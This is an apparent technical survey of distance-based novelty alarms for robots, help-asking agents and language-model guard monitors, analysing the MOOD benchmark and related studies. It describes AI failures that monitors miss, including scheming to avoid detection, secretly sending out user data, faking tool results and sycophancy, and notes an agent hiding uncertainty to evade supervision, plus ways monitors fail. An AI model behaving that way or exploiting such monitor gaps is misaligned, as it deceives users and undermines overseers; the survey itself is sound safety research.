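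The theorem also requires the mentor's policy to come from a known class that is simple enough to learn by standard methods. Without this condition, local generalisation isn't enough to avoid catastrophe. Suppose inputs fall evenly between 0 and 1, and this range is divided into 10,000 equal sections. In each section one of two actions is safe, and an answer about one section gives no information about the others. With L = 1, the wrong action can carry an average risk of 0.000025. An agent that asks 1,000 times in a million steps must guess in at least 9,000 sections, so it makes about 450,000 mistakes. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000, even though the mentor is safe.

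The guarantee also takes effect very slowly when the input has many dimensions. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound on regret shrinks as T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the bound on the share of queries as T^(−1/(4n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n the number of dimensions. With two dimensions, a million steps shrink these bounds to 6% and 25% of their initial values. With the 512 features of a small image classifier, both bounds are still about 99% of their initial values after a million steps. The algorithm could do better than its bounds, but the theorem gives no practical assurance at that size. Plaut describes a later version of the algorithm as theoretical grounding for asking for help when out-of-distribution and does not intend it for deployment.

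For cases where no mentor is available, Plaut describes a result with Liaw (2026) in which the agent either follows its usual policy or abstains for a reward of zero. The result assumes that the agent has access to each input's distance from a fully familiar point, and that rewards change gradually with distance. The agent therefore explores outwards from that point and abstains beyond a radius that is larger for longer runs. This achieves near-optimal reward in the long run, but it assumes that abstaining is always safe.

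### What a learned embedding can break

Plaut and colleagues allow the inputs in the theorem to be any embedding of the situation, not just raw measurements. They suggest that an OOD detector's score could replace the nearest-neighbour distance. The agent doesn't need to know the embedding, but the distances it uses must come from an embedding for which local generalisation holds.

Feature collapse breaks this condition. The earlier network keeps only x1, so the inputs (3, 0) and (3, 1000) are at distance 0. Suppose the mentor proceeds on the first but stops on the second, where proceeding is certain to cause a catastrophe. The payoffs of stopping and proceeding on the second input differ by 1, so the condition requires 1 ≤ L × 0, which no constant L satisfies. Once the agent has stored (3, 0) with the action "proceed", the distance rule will never make it ask before proceeding on (3, 1000),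 and proceeding there once reduces its product of payoffs to zero.

If the network almost discards x2, so that the features are (x1, 0.0001·x2), the two inputs are 0.1 apart, and the distance rule triggers a query about the second input only if its threshold is below 0.1. The theorem applies because L = 10 satisfies its assumption, but its bound on regret is proportional to L. If the coefficient on x2 were 10,000 times smaller, L would have to be 100,000, and the theorem would still hold but with a much weaker guarantee.

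An embedding can also fail without losing any information. Plaut gives the example of two spots on an X-ray that measure 3 mm and 3.1 mm. If the risk of cancer jumps at 3 mm, an embedding that records size in millimetres places two very different cases close together. Plaut argues that a more nuanced embedding would place them far apart. But to build it, someone would have to know where the risk jumps, which is part of what the agent needs help with. Plaut adds that close calls pose a related problem, because a car that misses another by inches is in nearly the same situation as one that crashes.

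Plaut acknowledges that perfect distances are unrealistic and leaves open whether standard OOD detectors measure similarity in a suitable embedding. Some clearly don't, such as the EEG detector that scored recordings as more typical the more slow activity they were missing.

### Why training data cannot choose the distance

Training a better embedding on the same data may not solve the problem, because the data can be equally consistent with distances that disagree about novel inputs. Suppose every training input has x2 = 0, and consider two distances:

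- d_A = |x1 − x1′|
- d_B = |x1 − x1′| + |x2 − x2′|

For the training inputs (3, 0) and (1, 0), both distances are 2. They agree on every other training pair too, because the second term of d_B is always zero for those pairs. But between (3, 0) and the novel input (3, 1000), d_A is 0 and d_B is 1,000, and the gap grows without limit as x2 increases. More training data with x2 = 0 can't distinguish the two distances. Held-out ID data can't either, since both distances give the same scores, threshold and false-alarm rate.

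For the coffee robot, x2 could be the number of vases on the counter. A robot that uses d_A treats a counter with a vase like any other counter, while one that uses d_B asks for help.

Using the Mahalanobis distance still requires choosing how much a difference in x2 should count. Because x2 doesn't vary in the training data, its weight in the distance depends entirely on the constant that regularisation adds to its variance, and the training data provides no basis for choosing that weight.

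A cautious robot could count every difference, as d_B does, but it would ask constantly, because almost every real situation is new in some respect, such as the colour of a mug or the pattern on a tablecloth. To ask less often without ignoring vases, it needs information from outside its training data.

The robot could learn that vases matter from the mentor's answer about a single counter with a vase, but it has to ask first, and under d_A it would ask only at random. If a vase appears in one step out of 1,000 and the robot asks at random 1% of the time, it will encounter about 100 vases for each one it asks about.

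Besides simulating known faults, engineers can use features from a network pretrained on more varied data, such as DINOv2, which may have learned from images in which x2 varied. Without direct evidence about x2, they must assume that differences that matter in the broader data also matter here. Engineers can also set alarms using physical knowledge. If a pressure gauge normally reads between 1 and 5, a reading of 1,000 should raise an alarm regardless of the network's features.

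### An agent that asked for help in the wrong place

CoinRun is a video game in which an agent jumps over gaps and avoids enemies to reach a coin. In training, the coin is always at the far right of the level, and the agent learns to collect it about 95% of the time. When researchers move the coin elsewhere, the agent jumps past it and runs to the right-hand wall. This is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent skilfully pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. "Get the coin" and "reach the wall" fit the training levels equally well, much like d_A and d_B.

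In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested whether such an agent could recognise the change and ask a mentor for help. The mentor was a second agent trained on levels with the coin in random places. Whenever the first agent's uncertainty passed a threshold, the mentor chose the next action. They ran each method on 1,000 levels.

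The first experiments used five measures of how undecided the agent was between actions. All five improved its results, but the agent seldom asked for help at the displaced coin. It asked most often at the right-hand wall, where the coin used to be. By then it had missed the coin, and in a more dangerous setting the harm might already have been done.

Trinh and colleagues then tried Deep SVDD, a detector that learns to map normal inputs close to a central point and scores new inputs by their distance from it. They tested one version on the game's images and another on the agent's features. Both did better than the measures of indecision, but no better than asking for help at random. With the agent's features, they found no link between the coin's appearance and the requests for help.

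To find out why, they trained two more networks directly on the changed levels to decide when to ask. The network given the images asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was in view and never when it wasn't. The network given only the agent's features asked 6.1% of the time when the coin was in view and 13.4% when it wasn't. It had learned to ask near ledges, where the coin often was. They concluded that the agent's features do not represent the coin at all.

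That would be feature collapse, but the evidence is indirect. The second network was trained to earn a high score, and asking near ledges worked very well, so it may not have learned to use a faint trace of the coin even if the features contained one. A more direct test would be to train an oracle of the kind Li and colleagues used to tell features with the coin in view from features without it.

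In a 2026 follow-up by Czempin and colleagues, reported by Plaut, the mentor took control for the rest of the level after the agent first asked for help. The two best methods were asking when the agent's highest action probability was low and asking with a fixed probability at every step, regardless of what was happening in the game. With a fixed probability of 1% per step, the agent has a 39% chance of having asked after 50 steps and an 87% chance after 200, so it will probably ask for help if a level is taking too long. Deep SVDD and an ensemble did no better than asking at the start of randomly chosen levels.

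Plaut points out that the timer succeeds only because running to the wrong place is harmless in CoinRun. It would be useless if the wall were deadly. No method did more than moderately well. The change is far subtler than a black frame or an unfamiliar kind of image, since only one small yellow object moves and everything else looks normal. The experiments show that a novel situation can matter a great deal without looking unusual, but they provide little evidence about how detectors handle inputs that look very different from the training data.

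### Robots on which distance alarms worked

Three robot studies from 2026 report more favourable results, at least in some conditions. *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection* (Ho, Ginting and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector for a robot that reads gauges in offices and industrial plants. The detector computes distances on the internal representation of a network that predicts the next video frame. The Mahalanobis distance flagged all 53 OOD clips, which lasted about ten seconds and showed glare, shadows and blur. It flagged them on average six seconds before a human observer noticed the problem.

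Ho and colleagues nevertheless prefer a score that measures how much the network's prediction differs from the next frame. With their loosest threshold, this score correctly classified about 91% of successes, known failures and OOD clips. They warn that the Mahalanobis detector is prone to overfitting and may flag valid readings just because they look different. Regularising the covariance made the detector more stable but erased much of the difference between normal and OOD clips.

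The reported figures for normal (success) clips also warrant caution. The Mahalanobis detector's accuracy on these clips was exactly 90%, 95% and 100% at the 90%, 95% and 100% thresholds. The test set has 45 success clips, and neither 90% nor 95% of 45 is a whole number, so those two figures may come from a smaller set or from the clips used to set the thresholds.

The study also illustrates the other two conditions. On the physical robot, one classification took about three minutes, mainly because of network delays, which is acceptable for reading gauges but far too slow for avoiding a collision. The fallback was easy and safe, since the robot just zoomed in and tried again when a reading was distant and blurry.

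Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, studied robot arms controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. They tested how well a Mahalanobis distance on the last-layer features predicted failure on six real tasks, including stacking blocks and tidying a kitchen. They measured this by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 if every failed run scores higher than every successful one. The distance scored between 0.78 and 1.00 with a model called X-VLA, and between 0.58 and 0.95 with another called π0.5. On the kitchen task, it scored 1.00 with X-VLA and 0.62 with π0.5, so the result again depended heavily on the network.

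The distance score tended to give early warnings but was less accurate than a check of whether the robot's successive plans agreed. Seligmann and colleagues therefore raise an alarm if either score is high. Using both added only 1–2% to the computing time. The combined check can still miss failures where the robot confidently stops or ignores an instruction, and they advise against relying on it alone for safety around people.

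The results were worse when robots faced new tasks. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared failure detectors on tasks they had been fitted to and on held-out tasks. The table gives the Mahalanobis detector's balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failed runs it flagged and the share of successful runs it did not flag. Guessing gives 50%.

| Robot model and setting | Seen tasks | Unseen tasks |
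|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, simulation | 67.0% | 51.3% |
| π0, simulation | 78.8% | 63.4% |
| π0.5, simulation | 63.7% | 61.1% |
| π0.5, real robot, cubes | 68.3% | 68.1% |
| π0.5, real robot, kitchen | 77.9% | 63.0% |

A likely reason for the larger drops is that a new task makes both successful and failed runs look unfamiliar. The distance may then correctly detect the new task but be useless for predicting failure. Park and colleagues trained a detector on runs labelled as successes or failures, and it scored between 71% and 97% on the same unseen tasks. This detector needs examples of failure, which may be expensive or dangerous to collect.

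### What the alarms cost

Most deployed systems encounter ordinary inputs far more often than novel ones, so most alarms can be false even when the false-alarm rate is low. Suppose a system receives 100,000 inputs, of which 100 are novel. The unnormalised Mahalanobis detector with SwinV2-B has an FPR95 of 58.2% on NINCO. At that rate, it would catch about 42 of the novel inputs and miss 58. It would also flag 5% of the 99,900 ordinary inputs, or 4,995. The mentor would receive about 5,037 alarms, of which fewer than 1% would be genuine.

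| FPR95 | Novel inputs caught | Novel inputs missed | Total alarms | Genuine alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 58.2% | 42 | 58 | 5,037 | 0.8% |
| 31.3% (with length normalisation) | 69 | 31 | 5,064 | 1.4% |
| 0% (perfect detection) | 100 | 0 | 5,095 | 2.0% |

At two minutes per alarm, the mentor would need about 168 hours for the alarms in the first row. A better detector catches more novel inputs but hardly changes the workload, because the number of false alarms depends only on the threshold. Raising the threshold to flag only 0.1% of ordinary inputs would cut the false alarms to about 100. It would also miss more novel inputs, and FPR95 doesn't measure how many more, since it describes the detector at only one threshold.

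False alarms also accumulate when an agent checks its distance repeatedly. If a robot makes 50 checks during a task and each has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, 92% of its normal runs will include at least one. Real checks are not independent, so the true figure would be lower. Park and colleagues avoid this problem by setting the false-alarm rate for a whole run, but they report results for target rates of 15%, 20% and 25%. At those rates, about one successful run in five would end in an unnecessary interruption.

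Whether this is acceptable depends on the fallback. A gauge-reading robot can easily zoom in five thousand extra times, but no surgeon could answer five thousand extra calls. Plaut argues that nobody should deploy an agent in a high-stakes setting if people can't at least partly supervise it, but expects commercial pressure to lead some companies to do so anyway. Mentors who receive a hundred false alarms for every real one may also stop taking them seriously.

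### Unfamiliar need not mean unsafe

Even a perfect novelty detector would often flag inputs that the model can handle. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *EqC*, tested a robot policy in simulated scenes that differed from its training in seven ways. It completed 83% of tasks with a new background and 85% with new lighting, but only 39% when the robot started from a new position. A detector that stopped the robot whenever the background was new would interrupt about five runs that would have succeeded for each one that would have failed.

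Zhang and colleagues' own alarm is designed to detect whether the policy is working rather than whether the scene is new. The policy starts with a random movement and improves it step by step, guided by a learned score. The alarm sounds if the improvements repeatedly depart from the pattern in expert demonstrations. It distinguished failed runs from successful ones with an AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.84 for an earlier method. Zhang and colleagues also used it to decide when an expert should take over. After they retrained a garment-folding robot on 12 of these expert interventions, its success rate rose from 30% to 98%. They didn't compare the alarm with a Mahalanobis or nearest-neighbour distance.

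Distance alarms are easiest to justify where errors can't be undone, because a few unnecessary stops may be acceptable there. A monitor that learns from failures also needs failures to learn from, which is unacceptable if a single failure would be catastrophic. These are good reasons to use distance as one of several triggers for caution. But distance doesn't help when a familiar situation is dangerous. A robot can drop a dish in a kitchen it has seen a thousand times, and a distance alarm gives no warning if the input's features look normal.

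Plaut also considers the objection that a misaligned agent, one whose goals differ from what its designers intended, would hide its uncertainty to avoid supervision. Plaut concedes that it probably would, but describes the approach as part of training an agent to be unsure of its objective, so that it has a reason to ask. The approach isn't meant to catch an agent that is already misaligned. A separate distance detector doesn't depend on the agent's willingness to ask, but it does depend on features the agent learned in training, which may leave out anything the agent didn't need to track, as with the coin.

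### Is "off-distribution" the right concept?

A more basic objection is that no fact about the world determines whether a situation is outside the training distribution. Every situation is new under some descriptions and familiar under others, as the two distances for the vase showed. For large language models, the training data are also huge and mostly unpublished, and Plaut notes that a situation may be new relative to fine-tuning but not to pretraining. On this view, the useful question is whether training leaves open what the system should do. In CoinRun, an agent trying to "get the coin" would act differently from one trying to "reach the wall" as soon as the coin moves. An agent that considered both goals could ask for help then, without measuring any distance.

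It is hard to get a system to consider the right alternatives. An ensemble of agents that all learned to run to the right would not disagree about where to go, which may be why the ensemble did so poorly in CoinRun. Language models can in principle list several readings of an instruction, but they don't reliably do so unprompted. In *HiL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026) found that leading coding agents scored 75–89% with complete instructions but 4–24% when they had to notice that something was unclear. Further training could close the gap.

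The theorem of Plaut and colleagues suggests a narrower defence of distance. Their proof requires only a limit on how much worse it could be to reuse an action that the mentor chose on a similar input. A distance that provides this limit is useful even if nobody can define the distribution or draw a boundary around it. But checking that a learned distance provides the limit requires knowing what the mentor would do, and how much harm other actions would cause, in situations that the training data don't cover.

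## Distance alarms on language-model conversations

Companies that run chatbots often use a second model, called a guard model, to check each conversation for harm. It is usually a language model fine-tuned on conversations labeled "safe" or "unsafe", so it may miss kinds of harm that its training examples didn't include. A distance alarm needs no examples of harm, because it flags any conversation whose activations lie far from those of ordinary safe conversations.

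Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, combined the two as follows:

1. Run the safe training conversations through the guard model and record the final hidden layer's activations at the last token of each.
2. Compute the mean and covariance of these vectors.
3. Compute the Mahalanobis distance of a new conversation's activations from this mean.
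4. Multiply the distance by a weight λ, add it to the guard model's own score, and flag the conversation if the sum passes a threshold.

They chose the largest λ that didn't reduce the share of familiar kinds of harm the monitor caught, so they needed no examples of unfamiliar harm to set it.

This detector fits one Gaussian to all safe conversations. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a version closer to the image detectors, with one mean for safe conversations, another for unsafe ones, and a shared covariance. This version uses the distance from a conversation to the nearer mean. A conversation that resembles known unsafe ones therefore counts as familiar, and the classifier has to flag it as unsafe.

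### What "training distribution" means for a pretrained model

An image classifier has a definite training set, but a language model is first trained to predict text from much of the web. That text probably includes insecure code, flattery, and stories about scheming machines. If "out-of-distribution" meant "absent from pretraining", hardly any conversation would qualify, and nobody could check whether the remaining few were really absent.

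Feng and colleagues use a narrower definition. They argue that a guard model learns which behaviour is acceptable mostly from later training on labelled examples, so they count a kind of harm as new if those examples don't include it. Saghir (2026), in *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, counts an input as OOD if it differs from the deployment reference, the set of ordinary inputs the detector was fitted on.

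Under both definitions, familiarity depends on a set of conversations that someone chose. A Swahili greeting is OOD for a detector fitted only to English conversations but ID for one fitted to English and Swahili conversations, even if both detectors use the same language model.

### The MOOD benchmark

Commercial guard models are trained on so many kinds of harm that it is hard to find a kind missing from their training data. For their benchmark, MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own guard models on a restricted set of 85,164 conversations. They took the prompts from HH-RLHF, a public collection of conversations with AI assistants, and had a language model write responses with varying degrees of harmful intent. The safe and unsafe labels came from a second model's judgments of how harmful each response was.

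They then tested the monitors on seven kinds of failure they had kept out of this set. The threshold allowed false alarms on 1% of 2,160 ordinary safe conversations. The table gives recall, the share of harmful conversations flagged, for monitors built on Gemma 2 9B, a language model with 9 billion parameters. The guard model in the last column was also trained on the other six kinds of failure and did not use distance.

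| Held-out failure | What the assistant does | Guard model | Guard + Mahalanobis | Guard trained on the other six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | Answers a harmful request disguised by a code or a fictional setting | 46.3% | 64.7% | 61.2% |
| Missing tools | Pretends that a failed or nonexistent software tool worked | 0.6% | 2.7% | 30.7% |
| Hidden tool use | Secretly sends out user data or changes permissions | 2.8% | 8.5% | 40.7% |
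| Insecure code | Writes code with security holes | 0.0% | 1.8% | 1.9% |
| Scheming | Plans harm in its written reasoning and tries to avoid detection | 37.1% | 47.7% | 81.6% |
| Extreme sycophancy | Flatters the user instead of answering truthfully | 49.9% | 53.8% | 58.2% |
| Controlling | Subtly steers the user towards self-damaging choices | 82.7% | 87.8% | 88.5% |

Feng and colleagues report that adding the distance raised average recall from 38.8% to 44.8%. Those averages include a test set of unsafe conversations like those in training, of which both monitors caught about 91%. Without that set, average recall over the seven held-out failures rose from 31.3% to 38.1%. This gain is slightly larger, but the monitor with the distance still misses more than three in five of the conversations it should catch.

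Adding the distance improved the eight-set average for all six language models tested, by 2.6 to 7.6 points. A second addition was perplexity, which measures how badly a language model trained on safe conversations predicts the text. With both additions, a guard model with 1.5 billion parameters had an average recall of 36.7%, slightly above the 36.0% of a guard model with 32 billion parameters and neither addition.

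The gain depends heavily on the threshold. With Gemma 2 9B, the distance added 1.2 points at a false-alarm rate of 0.5% and 12.2 points at 2%. Only about 22 safe conversations lie above the 1% threshold, so a few unusual ones can shift it. The result for the 1% setting is also inconsistent within the paper, at 43.1% in the comparison of thresholds and 44.8% in the main results.

Training on other failures helped more than distance did, averaging 51.8% over the seven sets. Part of this advantage comes from similarities between the sets. For example, adding only the hidden-tool conversations to the training data raised recall on missing tools from 0.6% to 28.4%. Neither approach helped much with insecure code, which resembles none of the other failures.

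The sets also differ in how new they are to the guard model. Feng and colleagues used a language model as a judge to search the guard model's training data for each failure. It flagged controlling behaviour in 7.8% of conversations and most of the other failures in about 1% or less. They attribute most of these matches to mistakes by the judge. But controlling behaviour is the failure the guard model catches best on its own, so it may be the least novel of the seven.

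### Have the activations collapsed?

Feng and colleagues plotted the activations of a guard model built on Qwen2.5-32B along their two main directions of variation to see why the distance helped more with some failures than others. The familiar conversations, both safe and unsafe, were spread mostly along one line. Sycophantic and controlling conversations fell along the same line, while insecure code and both kinds of tool deception lay far from it.

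They suggest that the network has collapsed distinctions that didn't matter for its training task, which would be feature collapse. This is plausible, but they didn't test it directly, and a plot of two directions can't show differences in the thousands of others. A new failure that falls on this line is harmful if it lands among the safe conversations. If it lands among known unsafe ones, the guard model will catch it, as it did with 86% of the controlling conversations.

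The oracle test described earlier could show whether the failure comes from fine-tuning or from the distance. Researchers would train one classifier to separate sycophantic from ordinary safe conversations using the guard model's activations, and another using those of the original pretrained model. If only the second succeeded, fine-tuning would have removed the difference or made it much harder to detect. If both succeeded, the difference would still be present in the guard model's activations, and the distance would be missing it.

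One result gives some evidence against collapse during fine-tuning. Distances computed on the pretrained Gemma model's last-token activations raised average recall only from 38.8% to 39.4%, while distances computed on the fine-tuned guard model's activations raised it to 44.8%. If fine-tuning had discarded the useful differences, the pretrained activations should have worked better, as they did for DINOv2 on images from other domains. But a plain Mahalanobis distance can miss differences that pretrained features contain, as it did with the untuned BERT in Ren and colleagues' test.

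Collapse also can't easily explain the worst results. Insecure code and tool deception lay far from the familiar line in the plot, yet the monitor built on the same model caught only 3.2% of the insecure code, 3.6% of the missing-tool conversations and 0.4% of the hidden tool use. Feng and colleagues' claim that the distance helped most with the sets farthest from the line is true only of relative gains, by which a rise from 0% to 3.2% is an infinite improvement. In percentage points, sycophancy and controlling each gained more than any of these three sets.

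The way the monitor combines its scores may be partly responsible. Suppose λ is 0.1 and the threshold is 5. A conversation with a distance of 90 and a guard score of −2 totals 7, so the monitor flags it. If the guard score is −6 instead, the total is 3 and the monitor doesn't flag it. A confident but wrong guard score can therefore cancel a large distance. Giving each score its own threshold, as Seligmann and colleagues did for robot arms, would prevent this, but each threshold would have to be stricter to keep the same false-alarm rate. Feng and colleagues report the distance only in combination with the guard score, so their results don't show how often such cancellation happens.

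Detectors may also fail because they reduce a whole conversation to one vector. Many average the activations over all tokens. If a safe text has two tokens with activations −1 and 1 and a harmful text has two tokens at 0, both averages are 0 and no distance between them can separate the texts. *AP-OOD* (2026) identifies this failure in earlier Mahalanobis detectors for text. The remedy is to summarise the token activations differently, since they still contain the information that the average loses. In MOOD, averaging the guard model's activations gave a recall of 39.3%, against 44.8% for the last token alone. But a brief failure in a long conversation may leave little trace at the last token.

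### Harmless conversations in Swahili

Feng and colleagues also machine-translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili. The guard model alone flagged none of them. It flagged 98.4% when they added the Mahalanobis distance and 10.9% when they added perplexity instead.

Swahili was new, and the distance correctly reflected that. But the same monitor flagged only 1.8% of the insecure code, which is also very different from the chat conversations in training. So the distance doesn't measure novelty in general, let alone danger. English conversations probably vary very little along the directions that encode language, so the Mahalanobis distance would magnify any change there.

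After Feng and colleagues added 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the detector's fitting data, the share flagged fell to 7.6%. So few examples could matter because they can greatly increase the variance along directions in which the English conversations barely vary. Suppose that 40,000 English conversations have a variance of 0.0001 along one direction and that Swahili conversations lie 1 unit away. That direction then adds 1²/0.0001 = 10,000 to the squared distance of each Swahili conversation. Adding 20 of them to the fitting data raises the variance to about 0.0006, which reduces the contribution to about 1,700. With those 20 included, the contribution can't exceed about 2,000, the ratio of English to Swahili conversations, however small the original variance. Feng and colleagues give typical distances of 50 to 100, or 2,500 to 10,000 when squared, so a change of this size could easily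 determine whether a conversation is flagged.

They take the result as evidence that developers can easily remove false alarms after checking that the conversations are harmless. That seems right for Swahili, although its false-alarm rate of 7.6% is still well above the 1% rate on English. Average recall stayed at 44.8% on harmful conversations, none of which were in Swahili. The added examples make every conversation in that direction look less suspicious, including a harmful Swahili conversation that the guard model misses. Testing harmful Swahili conversations before and after the change would show whether this matters. Developers would also have to find and check examples of every other harmless kind of novelty, such as a new file format or regional slang.

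*Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) reports what looks like the opposite result. Its detector, T3, learned only from safe English prompts, and it separated harmful prompts in 14 languages from safe ones with an AUROC of about 0.98 in each. But the safe test prompts came from the same English collection as the training data, so a detector that flagged every non-English prompt would do extremely well on the other 13 languages. T3 does just as well on harmful English prompts, so it isn't relying on language alone, but the test can't show whether it would accept a harmless question in German.

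### When harmful text scores as typical

Ganguly and colleagues also tested ordinary distance measures fitted to the text embeddings of safe prompts. On six sets of toxic or hateful text, the AUROC was 0.62 to 0.73 for the Mahalanobis distance and 0.77 to 0.84 for the nearest-neighbour distance. On six sets of harmful requests and jailbreaks, it was 0.22 to 0.54 for the Mahalanobis distance and 0.22 to 0.67 for the nearest-neighbour distance. On five of those six sets, the Mahalanobis distance tended to rank harmful requests as more typical than safe prompts. A request for dangerous instructions can be a short, well-formed question, much like a request for a recipe.

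T3 itself did much better. Its AUROC was 0.96 on AdvBench, a set of harmful instructions, compared with 0.27 for the Mahalanobis distance. T3 counts how often a prompt and the safe examples fall within each other's neighbourhoods. However, two of its four measures define a prompt's neighbourhood using the other test prompts, so the score depends on the rest of the batch. When set to catch 95% of harmful prompts, T3 flagged about 1–2% of safe ones with all four measures, but 20–35% without those two. A monitor that checks conversations one at a time may have a false-alarm rate closer to the higher range. T3 also did no better than chance at telling the preferred responses in HH-RLHF from the rejected ones, which often differ by only a few words.

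Saghir examined how a distance can rank harmful text backwards even when the features contain useful information. Saghir compared hateful with ordinary tweets of similar length, using nine measurements of how a small language model's activations change from layer to layer. A linear classifier trained on labelled examples had an AUROC of 0.644 on new tweets, while the Mahalanobis distance computed from the same measurements had an AUROC of 0.444.

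A group's average squared distance from the reference mean equals the squared distance of the group's centre from that mean plus the group's spread around its centre. The hateful tweets' centre was farther out than the ordinary tweets', which added 0.38, but they were more tightly clustered, which subtracted 2.08. Their average squared distance was therefore about 1.7 lower. When Saghir widened the hateful cluster to match the spread of the ordinary tweets, the AUROC rose to 0.545. Matching the spread of spam to that of ordinary messages lowered the AUROC from 0.742 to 0.636, because spam was more spread out and this had made it easier to detect by distance.

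The reversal isn't universal. In ten further comparisons, the distance did clearly better than chance in five and was inconclusive in the other five. The models had at most 4 billion parameters. The distance also used only nine summary measurements, which may lose much of the information in the full activations.

Text length can also make a detector look better than it is. Saghir tested another score, based on how activations spread and drift across layers, which detected spam with an AUROC of 0.919. Among messages of similar length, its AUROC fell to 0.530. On the same task, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.828 before matching for length and 0.848 after.

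### Detecting a change in how a model reasons

A distance might also reveal that a model has switched to an unreliable way of answering, even if the question looks ordinary. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned models to answer correctly when a prompt contained one of 16 names and to use a faulty shortcut when it contained one of 16 others. They fitted detectors to activations from easy questions that the models answered correctly, then tested them on hard questions with both kinds of names, none of which the detectors had seen.

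The Mahalanobis distance averaged an AUROC of 0.816 with Mistral 7B and 0.741 with Llama 3.1 8B, but results differed sharply between tasks. The detectors tried on Llama averaged between 0.89 and 0.97 on arithmetic. They averaged only 0.49 on questions about city populations and 0.53 on judging the sentiment of a text, although Llama had learned the faulty shortcuts for both. With Mistral, the average on the population task was 0.91. Detection was usually easier in an earlier version of the test that used only two names, probably because the detectors were responding to the names themselves.

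Changing the distance measure made little difference. Across tasks and layers, the Mahalanobis scores correlated at 0.97 with those of a detector based on local density. Johnston and colleagues found that no detector did well when the squared gap between the two groups' mean activations was less than 1% of the total variance.

A small ratio doesn't prove that the activations lacked the necessary information, though that pattern might suggest it. For example, if 1,000 directions each have a variance of 1 within each group, and the groups' means differ by 3 along just one of them, the ratio is about 9/1,000, or 0.9%. If both groups are Gaussian, a classifier that used only that direction would still have an AUROC of about 0.98.
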